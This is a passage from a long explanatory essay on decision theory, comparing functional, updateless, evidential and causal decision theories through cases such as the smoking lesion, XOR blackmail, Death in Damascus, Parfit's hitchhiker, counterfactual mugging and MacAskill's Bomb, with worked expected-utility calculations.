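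Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* reaches the same verdict with a formula that uses probabilities of counterfactuals instead of a graph. The agent's algorithm doesn't cause or explain a lesion that she was born with, so supposing that the algorithm gave a different answer doesn't change the probability that she has the lesion. Kocurek is a causal theorist who grants FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument.

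So one formula tells the agent to one-box and to smoke, which Gibbard and Harper had thought no consistent theory could do. But Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. The problem requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. It also gives the EDT agent false information, because if everybody around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke and smoking would not correlate with the lesion.

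### The tickle defence

An EDT agent may not need to refrain from smoking. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably does so by giving them a craving, which they can notice. This craving is the "tickle" in Eells's tickle defence. An agent who notices it can infer that she probably has the lesion, and after that, whether she smokes gives her no further evidence about it. In the figures above, her chance of surviving is 1% whether or not she smokes, so EDT recommends smoking, which is worth $11,000, over refraining, which is worth $10,000.

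*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a chapter of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, examines two assumptions behind this argument. One is that the gene or lesion works through desire. Bas van Fraassen proposed a version in which the gene or lesion also affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do. Ahmed answers that the real choice in that case is between not smoking and *trying* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene.

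The post casts more doubt on the other assumption, that the agent knows what she wants. An agent can maximise her expected utility without knowing what her utilities are. The post offers a repaired case, in which the gene produces a craving so strong that everyone with the gene would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have it. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. You like smoking slightly and fear cancer a great deal. Not smoking would then be excellent news, so EDT recommends that you refrain. The post expresses some doubt that even this case is coherent.

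An EDT agent can also lose the million in Newcomb's problem if she knows the facts about herself that the predictor used. Eells and Richard Jeffrey expected an agent to learn these facts as she deliberates. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes an obstacle to this that Brian Skyrms found. In Skyrms's model, the agent leans further towards whichever act currently looks better, and her choice becomes weaker evidence about what is in the box as she becomes more certain what she will choose. If she starts out undecided, the evidence is strong and she leans towards one-boxing. As she nears certainty, the evidence becomes too weak to outweigh the sure $1,000, and she leans back towards two-boxing. She therefore remains almost sure that she will one-box, without becoming certain.

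Huttegger thinks the agent has no reason to stop examining herself just because the two acts look equally good for a moment. If she carries on, the remaining evidence disappears, and in his model she ends up taking both boxes wherever she started. He allows exceptions for agents who don't expect to be fully effective in acting on their decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and more than EDT in the smoking lesion. The claim about the lesion fails against an EDT agent who can feel her own craving. If her self-knowledge also makes her two-box, FDT still beats her, but in Newcomb's problem. It needn't make her two-box, because a craving for tobacco is much easier to notice than whatever an expert predictor sees in you. An EDT agent who notices the craving but can't see what the predictor saw will smoke and take one box, and she will do exactly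 as well as an FDT agent in both problems. To show that FDT is better than EDT, its defenders need a case where self-knowledge doesn't help the EDT agent.

### Cheating Death in Damascus

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, replace the lesion with "XOR blackmail", a case from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

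An EDT agent pays, because once she has received the letter, paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are. This link remains however well she knows her own desires, because the letter guarantees it. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

The FDT agent also refuses to pay. Her model has a node for what she does on receiving the letter, and changing it changes when the letter arrives but not whether she has termites. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter comes. If she would pay, her expected loss is $1,000,000 × t from termites plus $1,000 × (1 − t) to the predictor, who writes to her only when she has no termites. If she would refuse, her expected loss is only $1,000,000 × t. (Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 even when no letter comes, which makes the gap slightly larger, but refusing is better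 either way.) This is a better case against EDT than the lesion, though it depends on a very unusual letter.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) gives a case without a predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin, and if it landed tails they will torture him. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and green 90% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red. He forgets each round after it ends, and he knows he will always make the same choice. He sees red. If he is a payer, he may have rigged this light himself, so the red is weaker evidence of tails. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although paying can't change the coin. Under CDT and FDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the argument fails on one disputed view of how to update when you don't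 know which round you are in.

One account of why FDT can one-box without choosing acts for the good news they bring looks at the factors upstream of an act. EDT weighs these factors by their probability *given* the act, whereas CDT uses their unconditional probability. FDT uses CDT's formula but counts a factor as upstream only if it doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is upstream of the agent's physical act but depends on her decision function, so FDT doesn't count it as upstream.

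The cases against CDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* all involve Death, who has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. You value your life at $1,000 and can either stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. A CDT agent who expects to be in one city prefers to be in the other. On Joyce's version of CDT, she settles at a 50.05% probability of staying and may do either. The FDT agent recognizes that Death will be in whichever city her decision function selects, so she stays and saves the dollar.

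Levinstein and Soares then add a third destination, Mount Olympus. Meeting Death there is worth $500 on balance because you get to talk to the gods, and not meeting him there is worth −$1. In either of the two cities, you get $1,000 if Death is elsewhere and nothing if he is there. Going to either city therefore pays more than climbing Olympus, wherever Death is waiting.

Every standard version of CDT holds Death's location fixed while comparing the acts. This rules out the climb, so CDT agents die in one of the cities and get nothing. The FDT agent compares $0 for each city with $500 for the climb, and climbs.

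Levinstein and Soares sum up the theory as advice to intervene on your algorithm and not on your action. Their formula is the one above, written as a sum over states of the world:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a)) · u(a, s)

Here u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. An agent who isn't sure which graph is right does the calculation for each candidate graph and averages the results, weighting each by how probable she thinks its graph is.

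Joyce's "murder lesion" is a harder case for the theory. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of people have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. Levinstein and Soares point out that a lesion can't change what a fixed function returns for fixed inputs, so it must act on the body in some other way. In the version they work out, the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's reasoning. When it doesn't, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT shoots. They concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers say much the same about their empty boxes, but Levinstein and Soares distinguish the two cases because the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the function's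 output and the lesion doesn't.

They also concede that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided for it to settle anything, so they rest their case on the other problems. They concede, too, that FDT lacks a full theory of what would follow if a function had a different output, and of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as giving the same answer. Their own examples show this gap. They hold that if Death is reliable, his prediction depends on your algorithm even if he only looks you up in an appointment book. But they also imagine a predictor who relies only on eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this sees no dependence and takes both boxes, although the predictor is as accurate about blue-eyed people as Newcomb's is about everyone. She therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a prediction depends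 on her algorithm.

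## What does it mean to choose a policy before taking in the evidence?

How an agent's theory treats evidence makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because she sees nothing useful before she chooses, but it matters when a predictor acts on what she *would* do after seeing something. In XOR blackmail, for example, the FDT agent compared agents who pay with agents who refuse as if no letter had come yet. Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to make every choice this way, as if she had not yet seen the evidence.

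Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code, S, and a string of data, X, which contains all your memories and everything you have sensed. You return another string, Y, as your decision. To choose Y, you consider what would follow from S returning each possible string on input X.

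Dai first considers the consequences of your choice inside other programs. If a program calls S as a subroutine with input X, it gets Y back, and the rest of its run may depend on Y. Your choice makes the same difference in a program that uses a different subroutine, if that subroutine always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical universe as another program, which contains you as a subroutine. If Newcomb's predictor runs a copy of you, the universe computes S's answer once to fill the boxes and once to move your arm, and your choice of output determines both results.

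A UDT agent may not know which program her universe is, so she has a list of candidate programs and a utility function over the ways they might all run. In the simplest case, what she wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in another. Her preferences then reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run, and those probabilities are her prior. Dai doesn't settle which prior is right, though he suggests that by default the agent should consider every mathematical structure.

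McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule as a formula:

EU(X, Y) = Σₑ M(X, Y, e) · U(e)

Here e is a list of complete histories, one for each program, and U(e) is the utility of the whole list. In the simplest case, U(e) is the sum of the histories' utilities, each multiplied by its program's prior probability. M is what Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition" about how the programs would run, and M(X, Y, e) is the probability that they would run as e describes if S returned Y on input X. The agent computes EU(X, Y) for every possible output Y and returns the output with the highest value.

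Dai doesn't explain how the mathematical intuition works. It has the same role in UDT as the graph G has in FDT, and how to construct G is also unexplained.

### Two copies with different labels

The rule above, which Dai later named UDT1, selects the best output for one input at a time. In 2010 he found a problem that it seems to get wrong. Omega, the usual name in these puzzles for a very powerful and honest predictor, has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and you are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

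To use UDT1, you need to know what your choosing A would imply about number 2's choice. Perhaps it implies that number 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, your choosing B would imply that number 2 chooses B, so you expect $0 either way. Or perhaps your choosing either option implies that number 2 chooses the other. You then expect $10 either way, so you might as well choose A. But number 2 runs the same program and reasons the same way, so number 2 also chooses A and you both get nothing.

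Dai's correction, UDT1.1, is to put the label aside and compare whole policies. With two labels and two options there are four:

| Choice for label 1 | Choice for label 2 | Each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they choose the policy in the third row, copy 1 looks up its label there and chooses A, copy 2 does the same and chooses B, and each gets $10.

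In McAllister's notation, with f for a policy and f(X) for the output that it assigns to input X, the corrected rule is:

f* = argmax_f Σₑ M(f, e) · U(e), and on input X, return f*(X)

M(f, e) is now the probability that the programs would run as e describes if the agent's outputs followed f for every input. The search for f* does not use the input X, so an agent could find f* before receiving any input, remember it, and afterwards only look up the output that f* gives for X.

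UDT1 would also earn the $10 if it had a suitable mathematical intuition, such as that number 1 will choose A whatever number 2 does, and that number 2 will choose B whatever number 1 does. But then the agent's designer has solved the coordination problem and written the solution into its beliefs. With UDT1.1, the agent finds the solution itself.

The correction relies on both copies having the same program and preferences. Two agents with different programs and aims have no single policy to choose, and Dai took the example to suggest that logical links between agents may not be enough to produce a fair outcome in general.

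### Using evidence without updating on it

An agent who updates on X in the ordinary Bayesian way gives probability zero to every world in which she would not have seen X, and scales up the rest. A UDT agent keeps the weights of all the worlds unchanged. If nothing in a world depends on her output for X, that world contributes the same amount to her expected utility whatever she chooses, so she can ignore it.

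An agent that chooses its policy in advance usually still responds to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and she scores the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour drawn. Her best opening answer is 1/2. If the first ball is red, her best next answer is 4/9, because red comes next in four-ninths of the orderings that begin with red. She can find these answers without Bayes's rule by searching for the policy with the best average score over all possible orderings. Her answer for the history "red" affects her score only in orderings that begin with red, so only those orderings determine which answer is best.

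The same thing happens whenever two conditions hold. What the agent sees in each world must not depend on her policy, and her payoff in that world must depend only on what her policy tells her to do about what she sees there. Her expected utility by the prior then splits into one term for each observation x:

EU(f) = Σₓ P(x) · V(x, f(x))

P(x) is the prior probability of seeing x, and V(x, f(x)) is the average utility of doing f(x) in the worlds where she sees x. Changing the policy's act for one observation changes only one term. So the best policy assigns to each x the act that looks best after updating on x.

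Predictors can break both conditions. They can choose what the agent sees based on her policy, and they can pay her in one world for what she would have done in another. UDT and theories that update can then lead to different choices, as in the next three problems.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a case of Derek Parfit's. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver comes along. The driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this later but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

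Suppose the agent has reached the city. If she follows CDT, she refuses to pay, because paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. If she follows EDT, she refuses too. In Newcomb's problem her act was evidence about whether the million was in the box, but here she already knows that she is alive, and she would learn from paying only that she had lost $1,000. In the desert, either agent can foresee that she would refuse, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver probably leaves her there.

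A UDT agent compares the two policies as they looked before she knew whether she would get a ride. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest and dishonest promises, the sums are:

Pay on reaching the city: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse on reaching the city: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

So she pays, even though she knows once she is in the city that the driver can't put her back in the desert. She is carrying out the policy with the higher prior value, which includes the worlds in which the driver leaves her behind.

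### The transparent Newcomb problem

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind after seeing both boxes full. Should an agent who sees both boxes full leave the $1,000 in box A?

A CDT agent takes both boxes, as she did when box B was opaque. An EDT agent now takes both as well. She can see the million, so her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, and taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee this, so both kinds of agent nearly always find box B empty. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold to avoid seeing what was in the box.

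A UDT agent has four policies to compare, because she can do one thing if box B is full and another if it is empty. The forecast is right 99% of the time:

| Policy | Forecast right | Forecast wrong | Value by the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave box A if B is full, take both if B is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave box A in either case | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both in either case | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
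| Take both if B is full, leave box A if B is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The first policy is best, so if she sees that box B is full, she leaves box A. If she saw that box B was empty, she would take both, because the predictor doesn't base anything on what she does in that case. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical blog post, maintains that taking both boxes is rational even when both are full, although the people who do it mostly end up with $1,000.

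Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same figures with an FDT graph. It has one node for the agent's output on seeing a full box and another for her output on seeing an empty one, and the prediction determines which node controls her body. When she sees the full box, she evaluates two-boxing by setting the "full" node to "two boxes" and tracing the effects through the graph. Although she can see the million, she then imagines a case in which the predictor has probably left the box empty and the "empty" node controls her body.

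This looks much stranger than paying the driver, but the two problems have the same payoffs. If you add $1,001,000 to every outcome in the hitchhiker problem, being saved and paying is worth $1,000,000, being saved and refusing is worth $1,001,000, and dying is worth $1,000. The two policies are then worth $990,010 and $11,000, as in the table. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because the box problem draws attention to the cash you would give up, while the hitchhiker problem draws attention to a death in the desert. Refusing to pay the driver also means cheating somebody who saved your life.

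### Counterfactual mugging

The third problem is due to Vladimir Nesov, who introduced it in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid $100 had the coin landed tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks you to pay. (In Dai's post the sides of the coin are the other way round.)

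CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. Once they update on the coin having landed tails, paying would lose them $100 and gain them nothing. The reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked them before the toss.

A UDT agent gives the two sides of the coin the weights they had at the start:

Pay on tails: ½ × $10,000 + ½ × (−$100) = $4,950

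Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

So she pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* justifies this using two universes, one for heads and one for tails. Her decision affects both, and both have equal weight. When Omega asks for money, she learns that she is in the tails universe, but this doesn't change the weights.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Dai writes the problem as a short program in which one branch calls S and the other calls a function that predicts S. The agent has to examine that function and judge how closely its output would match her own. If the function is right with probability r, both about people who would pay and about people who would refuse, then paying is worth $5,000r − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − r). Paying is therefore better when r is above 0.505.

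The agent also has to be right about the rules. Somebody could toss a coin repeatedly until it landed tails and then ask for the money, with no intention of giving out a prize. Barnett treats this swindle as a different decision problem. If heads never leads to a prize, the policy of paying has negative expected value under the prior, and an updateless agent who knows this will refuse.

Counterfactual mugging is more demanding than the other two problems. The hitchhiker in the city is probably alive because she is somebody who pays, and an agent looking at a full box B probably has the million because she is willing to leave box A. Each gives up $1,000 and keeps something much more valuable. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays after the coin lands tails is $100 poorer and knows that nobody received the prize. The calculation shows that refusing to update commits her to paying, but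 it doesn't settle whether she should.

### Choosing policies and not updating

Soares and Fallenstein call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates policies instead of acts, reasoning that an agent who follows such a theory picks her policy before she updates. Evaluating policies and choosing before updating often go together, but an agent can do either without the other.

UDT1 is updateless but doesn't choose policies. In counterfactual mugging, it compares only two outputs for the input "tails", paying and refusing. The agent pays because she has kept the heads branch in her calculation, and she doesn't need to consider her outputs for other inputs. In the game with two copies, the agent needs to choose a whole policy but doesn't need to be updateless. Learning that she is number 1 doesn't rule out any possible world, since both copies exist whichever one she is. She could update on her label,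 then choose a whole policy, and still get the $10.

An agent can also choose a policy after updating, and then she refuses to pay Omega. Barnett works this out for a version of the problem with a payment of $5 and a prize of $1,000,000. If a policy-choosing agent takes it as given that the coin landed tails, the policy of paying is worth −$5 and she refuses. If she treats the coin as still random, the policy is worth $499,997.50 and she pays. Nothing in the idea of choosing a policy tells her which to do. In counterfactual mugging the possibilities are:

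| | Updates on the coin | Keeps the prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses an act | CDT and EDT: refuse | UDT1: pays |
| Chooses a policy | Barnett's agent, if she takes tails as given: refuses | UDT1.1: pays |

UDT also shares FDT's idea that the agent should vary the output of her algorithm, not just her physical act. Soares and Fallenstein treat this as a separate insight from choosing policies.

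FDT, as formulated in the last section, belongs with UDT1 because the agent chooses a single output without discarding any worlds. So FDT and UDT agree on all three problems, provided that the P in FDT's formula is the agent's prior. If P already includes the result of the coin toss, the agent will refuse to pay Omega.

The game with two copies is a problem for this version of FDT too. The agent's graph has one node for her output on label 1 and another for her output on label 2, and she sets only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she chooses the whole table at once, which avoids this problem. They note that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents. Their preferred version is very close to UDT1.1. The main difference is that an FDT agent uses a graph to find out what depends on her policy, while a UDT agent uses her mathematical intuition.

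### Policies without decision functions

Two philosophers have proposed theories that choose policies without supposing that a mathematical function has a different output. Christopher Meacham published his in 2010. By Barnett's account, Meacham thinks it a regrettable feature of a decision theory if its followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, given the chance. He calls a theory "cohesive" if it doesn't have this feature. In his theory the agent chooses a comprehensive strategy, π, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could ever face. She picks the strategy with the highest value of:

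EU(π) = Σᵢ Cr(ICrᵢ) Σₒ ICrᵢ(o : π) · U(o)

Each ICrᵢ is a possible set of *initial credences*, the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence. Cr(ICrᵢ) is how confident she is that this set is hers. ICrᵢ(o : π) is the probability of outcome o with strategy π, according to those credences. Meacham deliberately leaves the colon ambiguous so that both causal and evidential theorists can use the formula.

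Meacham's agent uses her initial credences where Dai's uses a prior, so she pays Omega if those credences make heads and tails equally likely. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why beliefs formed without evidence should guide somebody who has plenty of it. To explain one-boxing, we need to look at the choice from a *time* before the prediction, but it doesn't follow that we should also set aside everything we know.

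Barnett's own theory, policy-based causal decision theory, is the relative of Spohn's in which the agent intervenes on the node for what kind of agent she is. She starts from what she believes now and chooses the act a with the highest value of:

EU(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π(D, a))) · U(o)

Here Cr stands for her current credences and π(D, a) for being the kind of agent who does a in decision problem D. The node represents the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements her way of deciding. For an AI, this is its original source code, even if somebody first wrote it on paper.

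Because the node is physical, the theory can disagree with UDT about twins. Suppose a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy node for both agents. It causes both acts, so each agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against the other. If the professor instead asks each student to build an agent with their favourite decision theory, and both happen to write the same algorithm, each agent has its own policy node. Changing one node doesn't affect the other, so each agent defects. A UDT agent cooperates in both cases, because the two programs give the same outputs wherever they came from.

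Barnett's policies are also narrower than Meacham's. Two policies count as the same if they agree about the problem at hand. Barnett's reason is a case about a gym, developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you get $100 off if you registered your interest last year. You can't remember whether you did, and you give it probability p. Signing up is worth p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50, so you should do it only if p is at least one half. But the best complete plan was to register and then sign up. If you chose between complete plans and assumed that you had kept to the best one, you would sign up no matter how unlikely it was that you had registered. Barnett avoids this by letting the agent choose only what she does now, while she remains uncertain about whether she registered.

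This is a sensible answer about the gym, but it means the agent chooses only one entry in a policy, not the whole policy. If having label 1 and having label 2 count as different decision problems, she seems to face the same difficulty as a UDT1 agent in the game with two copies.

Barnett's agent is only partly updateless. She ignores what she has observed about events that happened after her policy came into existence and before her act. Omega tosses its coin in this interval, so she treats the toss as random and pays. If Omega had tossed the coin before anybody wrote her program, she could take the result into account and refuse. A UDT agent whose prior gives each side of the coin a probability of one half would pay in both cases. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for ignoring the coin in counterfactual mugging, but defends the rule by pointing to Parfit's hitchhiker, where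 an agent who follows it gets out of the desert.

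## Should an agent keep to a policy that costs it something in the case it actually meets?

An updateless agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box, or pays a driver who has already brought her to safety, loses money in the situation she is actually in. The main argument for doing so is that people who behave this way end up richer. One-boxers often taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" In Howard Sobel's version of Newcomb's problem, which Barnett quotes, a psychologist offers you $1,000. He tells you that last Friday he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse. He has tried this on 200 people. 100 took the cash and 100 refused, and he misjudged only one person. So the refusers got at least $99,000,000 in total, and the takers at most $1,100,000.

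A causal theorist can accept these figures and repeat Joyce's reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reply begs the question against a new theory, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational. To use wealth as a test, they need a way to exclude problems that really are rigged.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. By this definition, Newcomb's problem is fair, but a problem in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT is not. They claim FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, and they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which a rival theory outperforms it.

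Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on acts, but the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. Intuitively, we should test the CDT agent against a copy of itself, but they have no general method for translating problems this way.

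The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, objects to the word "depends". In *On Functional Decision Theory* he points out that a causal theorist won't accept that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. If we count evidential dependence instead, he says, EDT will often beat FDT. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents earn more in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

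In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a reversed version of the problem called "Newcomb's Revenge". The boxes look the same, but a demon has predicted what you would do in Newcomb's *original* problem and put the million in the opaque box only if you would have taken both boxes there. Everyone, including FDT agents, takes both boxes in the new problem. But people who would one-box in the original get $1,000, while people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

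By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, the Revenge is unfair because its payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the Revenge and the original problem, since in each the demon gives a million to people with a certain disposition. If you think the prediction depends on your present choice, the two do differ, because you can get the million by one-boxing in the original but not by any choice in the Revenge. A two-boxer thinks the million is equally out of reach in both. The fairness test therefore won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept FDT's notion of dependence.

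A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that we meet problems like Newcomb's all the time, whenever somebody decides whether to trust us, and that vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cases may not have the payoffs of a Newcomb problem. On this view, whether one-boxers end up richer depends partly on which problems people actually meet.

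The complaint about rewarding irrationality has less force when nobody gets a reward. Suppose Death has perfectly predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for you there. Somebody offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1, and Death can't predict how it will land. You value survival at $1,000,000, and tossing the coin to choose a city would give you an even chance of it. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a CDT agent refuses to buy the coin. She believes she will die, but she holds Death's location fixed when she compares her options, so she calculates as if she already had at least an even chance of escape. That looks like a plain mistake. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists wouldn't agree that CDT gets such cases wrong.

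But in the comments under his own post, Schwarz worked out a case he found "perplexing". Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote. They reason from the same data, so they will agree unless a cosmic ray has affected one of them, in which case it would be better to land early. Intuitively, they should all vote to carry on. But a pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which means that something has gone wrong. So CDT seems to recommend voting to land, and if all three follow it, the plane lands early even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz noted that this seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that is fairly easy to set up.

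### The Bomb

The best-known case against FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

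CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, even though you can see the bomb. To see why, suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing $1 billion. These are the expected losses for each way of responding to a bomb in Left:

| Response to seeing the bomb | Expected loss by the prior | Loss given that the bomb is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take Left | Less than a trillionth of a cent | $1,000,000,000 |
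| Take Right | Almost exactly $100 | $100 |

In the first column, someone who would take Left nearly always finds no bomb and pays nothing, while someone who would take Right nearly always finds a bomb and pays $100. MacAskill and the defenders of FDT can both accept every number in the table. He thinks an agent who can see the bomb should use the second column, and they think she should still use the first.

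Under the prior, Left is better unless death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. An agent who wouldn't accept any risk of death to save money would take Right by either column, but few people value their lives like that, and anyone who drives across town to save $100 runs a far greater risk.

MacAskill's argument rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you most. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this. Abram Demski replied in the comments that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a predictable way of putting agents into it, which he calls the "construction", and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death and the others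 each save $100.

That reply doesn't help the agent who burns, and MacAskill has removed every later benefit that might console her. But under Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who has reached the city in Parfit's hitchhiker problem shouldn't pay the driver either, because she knows that paying will only lose her $1,000. If you think she should pay because refusers die in the desert, you have already rejected the principle. You could still take Right in the Bomb case, but you would need another reason, or you would have to say that the hitchhiker should pay because she promised to, not because paying is in her interest.

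The stipulated error rate may also distort our intuitions. Suppose you valued your life at $1 billion and thought there was one chance in a million that the story was false and that somebody puts bombs in Left whatever people would do. By the prior, the policy of taking Left would then cost you about $1,000 in expectation and taking Right only $100, so even an updateless agent would take Right. Any doubt greater than one in ten million would be enough. Nobody could be that sure of a real predictor, so some of our horror at taking Left may come from a sensible doubt that we are supposed to set aside.

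Wei Dai noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty box, it took Left, so a bomb in Left means the predictor made a mistake. Her forecast then didn't depend on what you do on seeing a bomb, so UDT recommends Right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* closes this gap by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

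If the simulation did see a bomb, Dai continues, then you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Somebody who cares only about herself could reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she chooses. If she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because its utility function applies to whole histories of the world and doesn't mark which person is "me". Dai sees no reason to give an AI such values, but he thinks humans plausibly have them.

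Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she hasn't bound herself and that, given her values, she could call Right rational. He wasn't sure how to answer her unless such values could be shown to be wrong. Dai invented UDT, so it is a substantial concession for him to allow that the theory may give ordinary people the wrong advice.

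### Blackmail, procreation and a dog-walker

The same dispute arises in a less exotic case, blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares take a problem from Soares and Fallenstein in which a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop the program. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

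Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent who would pay loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse gets a letter 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing, even with the letter in hand. Above an error rate of 0.1% it recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, which is presumably a slip for 0.11%.)

Schwarz lowers the demand to $1. Paying it will prevent your ruin, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A commenter objected that he had misread FDT, which recommends paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz replied that he needs only one error rate at which FDT recommends refusing. He is right. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing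 whenever the blackmailer errs less than once in a million.

Schwarz's blackmailer and MacAskill's predictor both make mistakes, so their victims are very rare but possible. One comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* dismisses such cases on the grounds that a rival theory does better only in worlds with zero probability. That would be true of a perfect predictor, who never blackmails a refuser.

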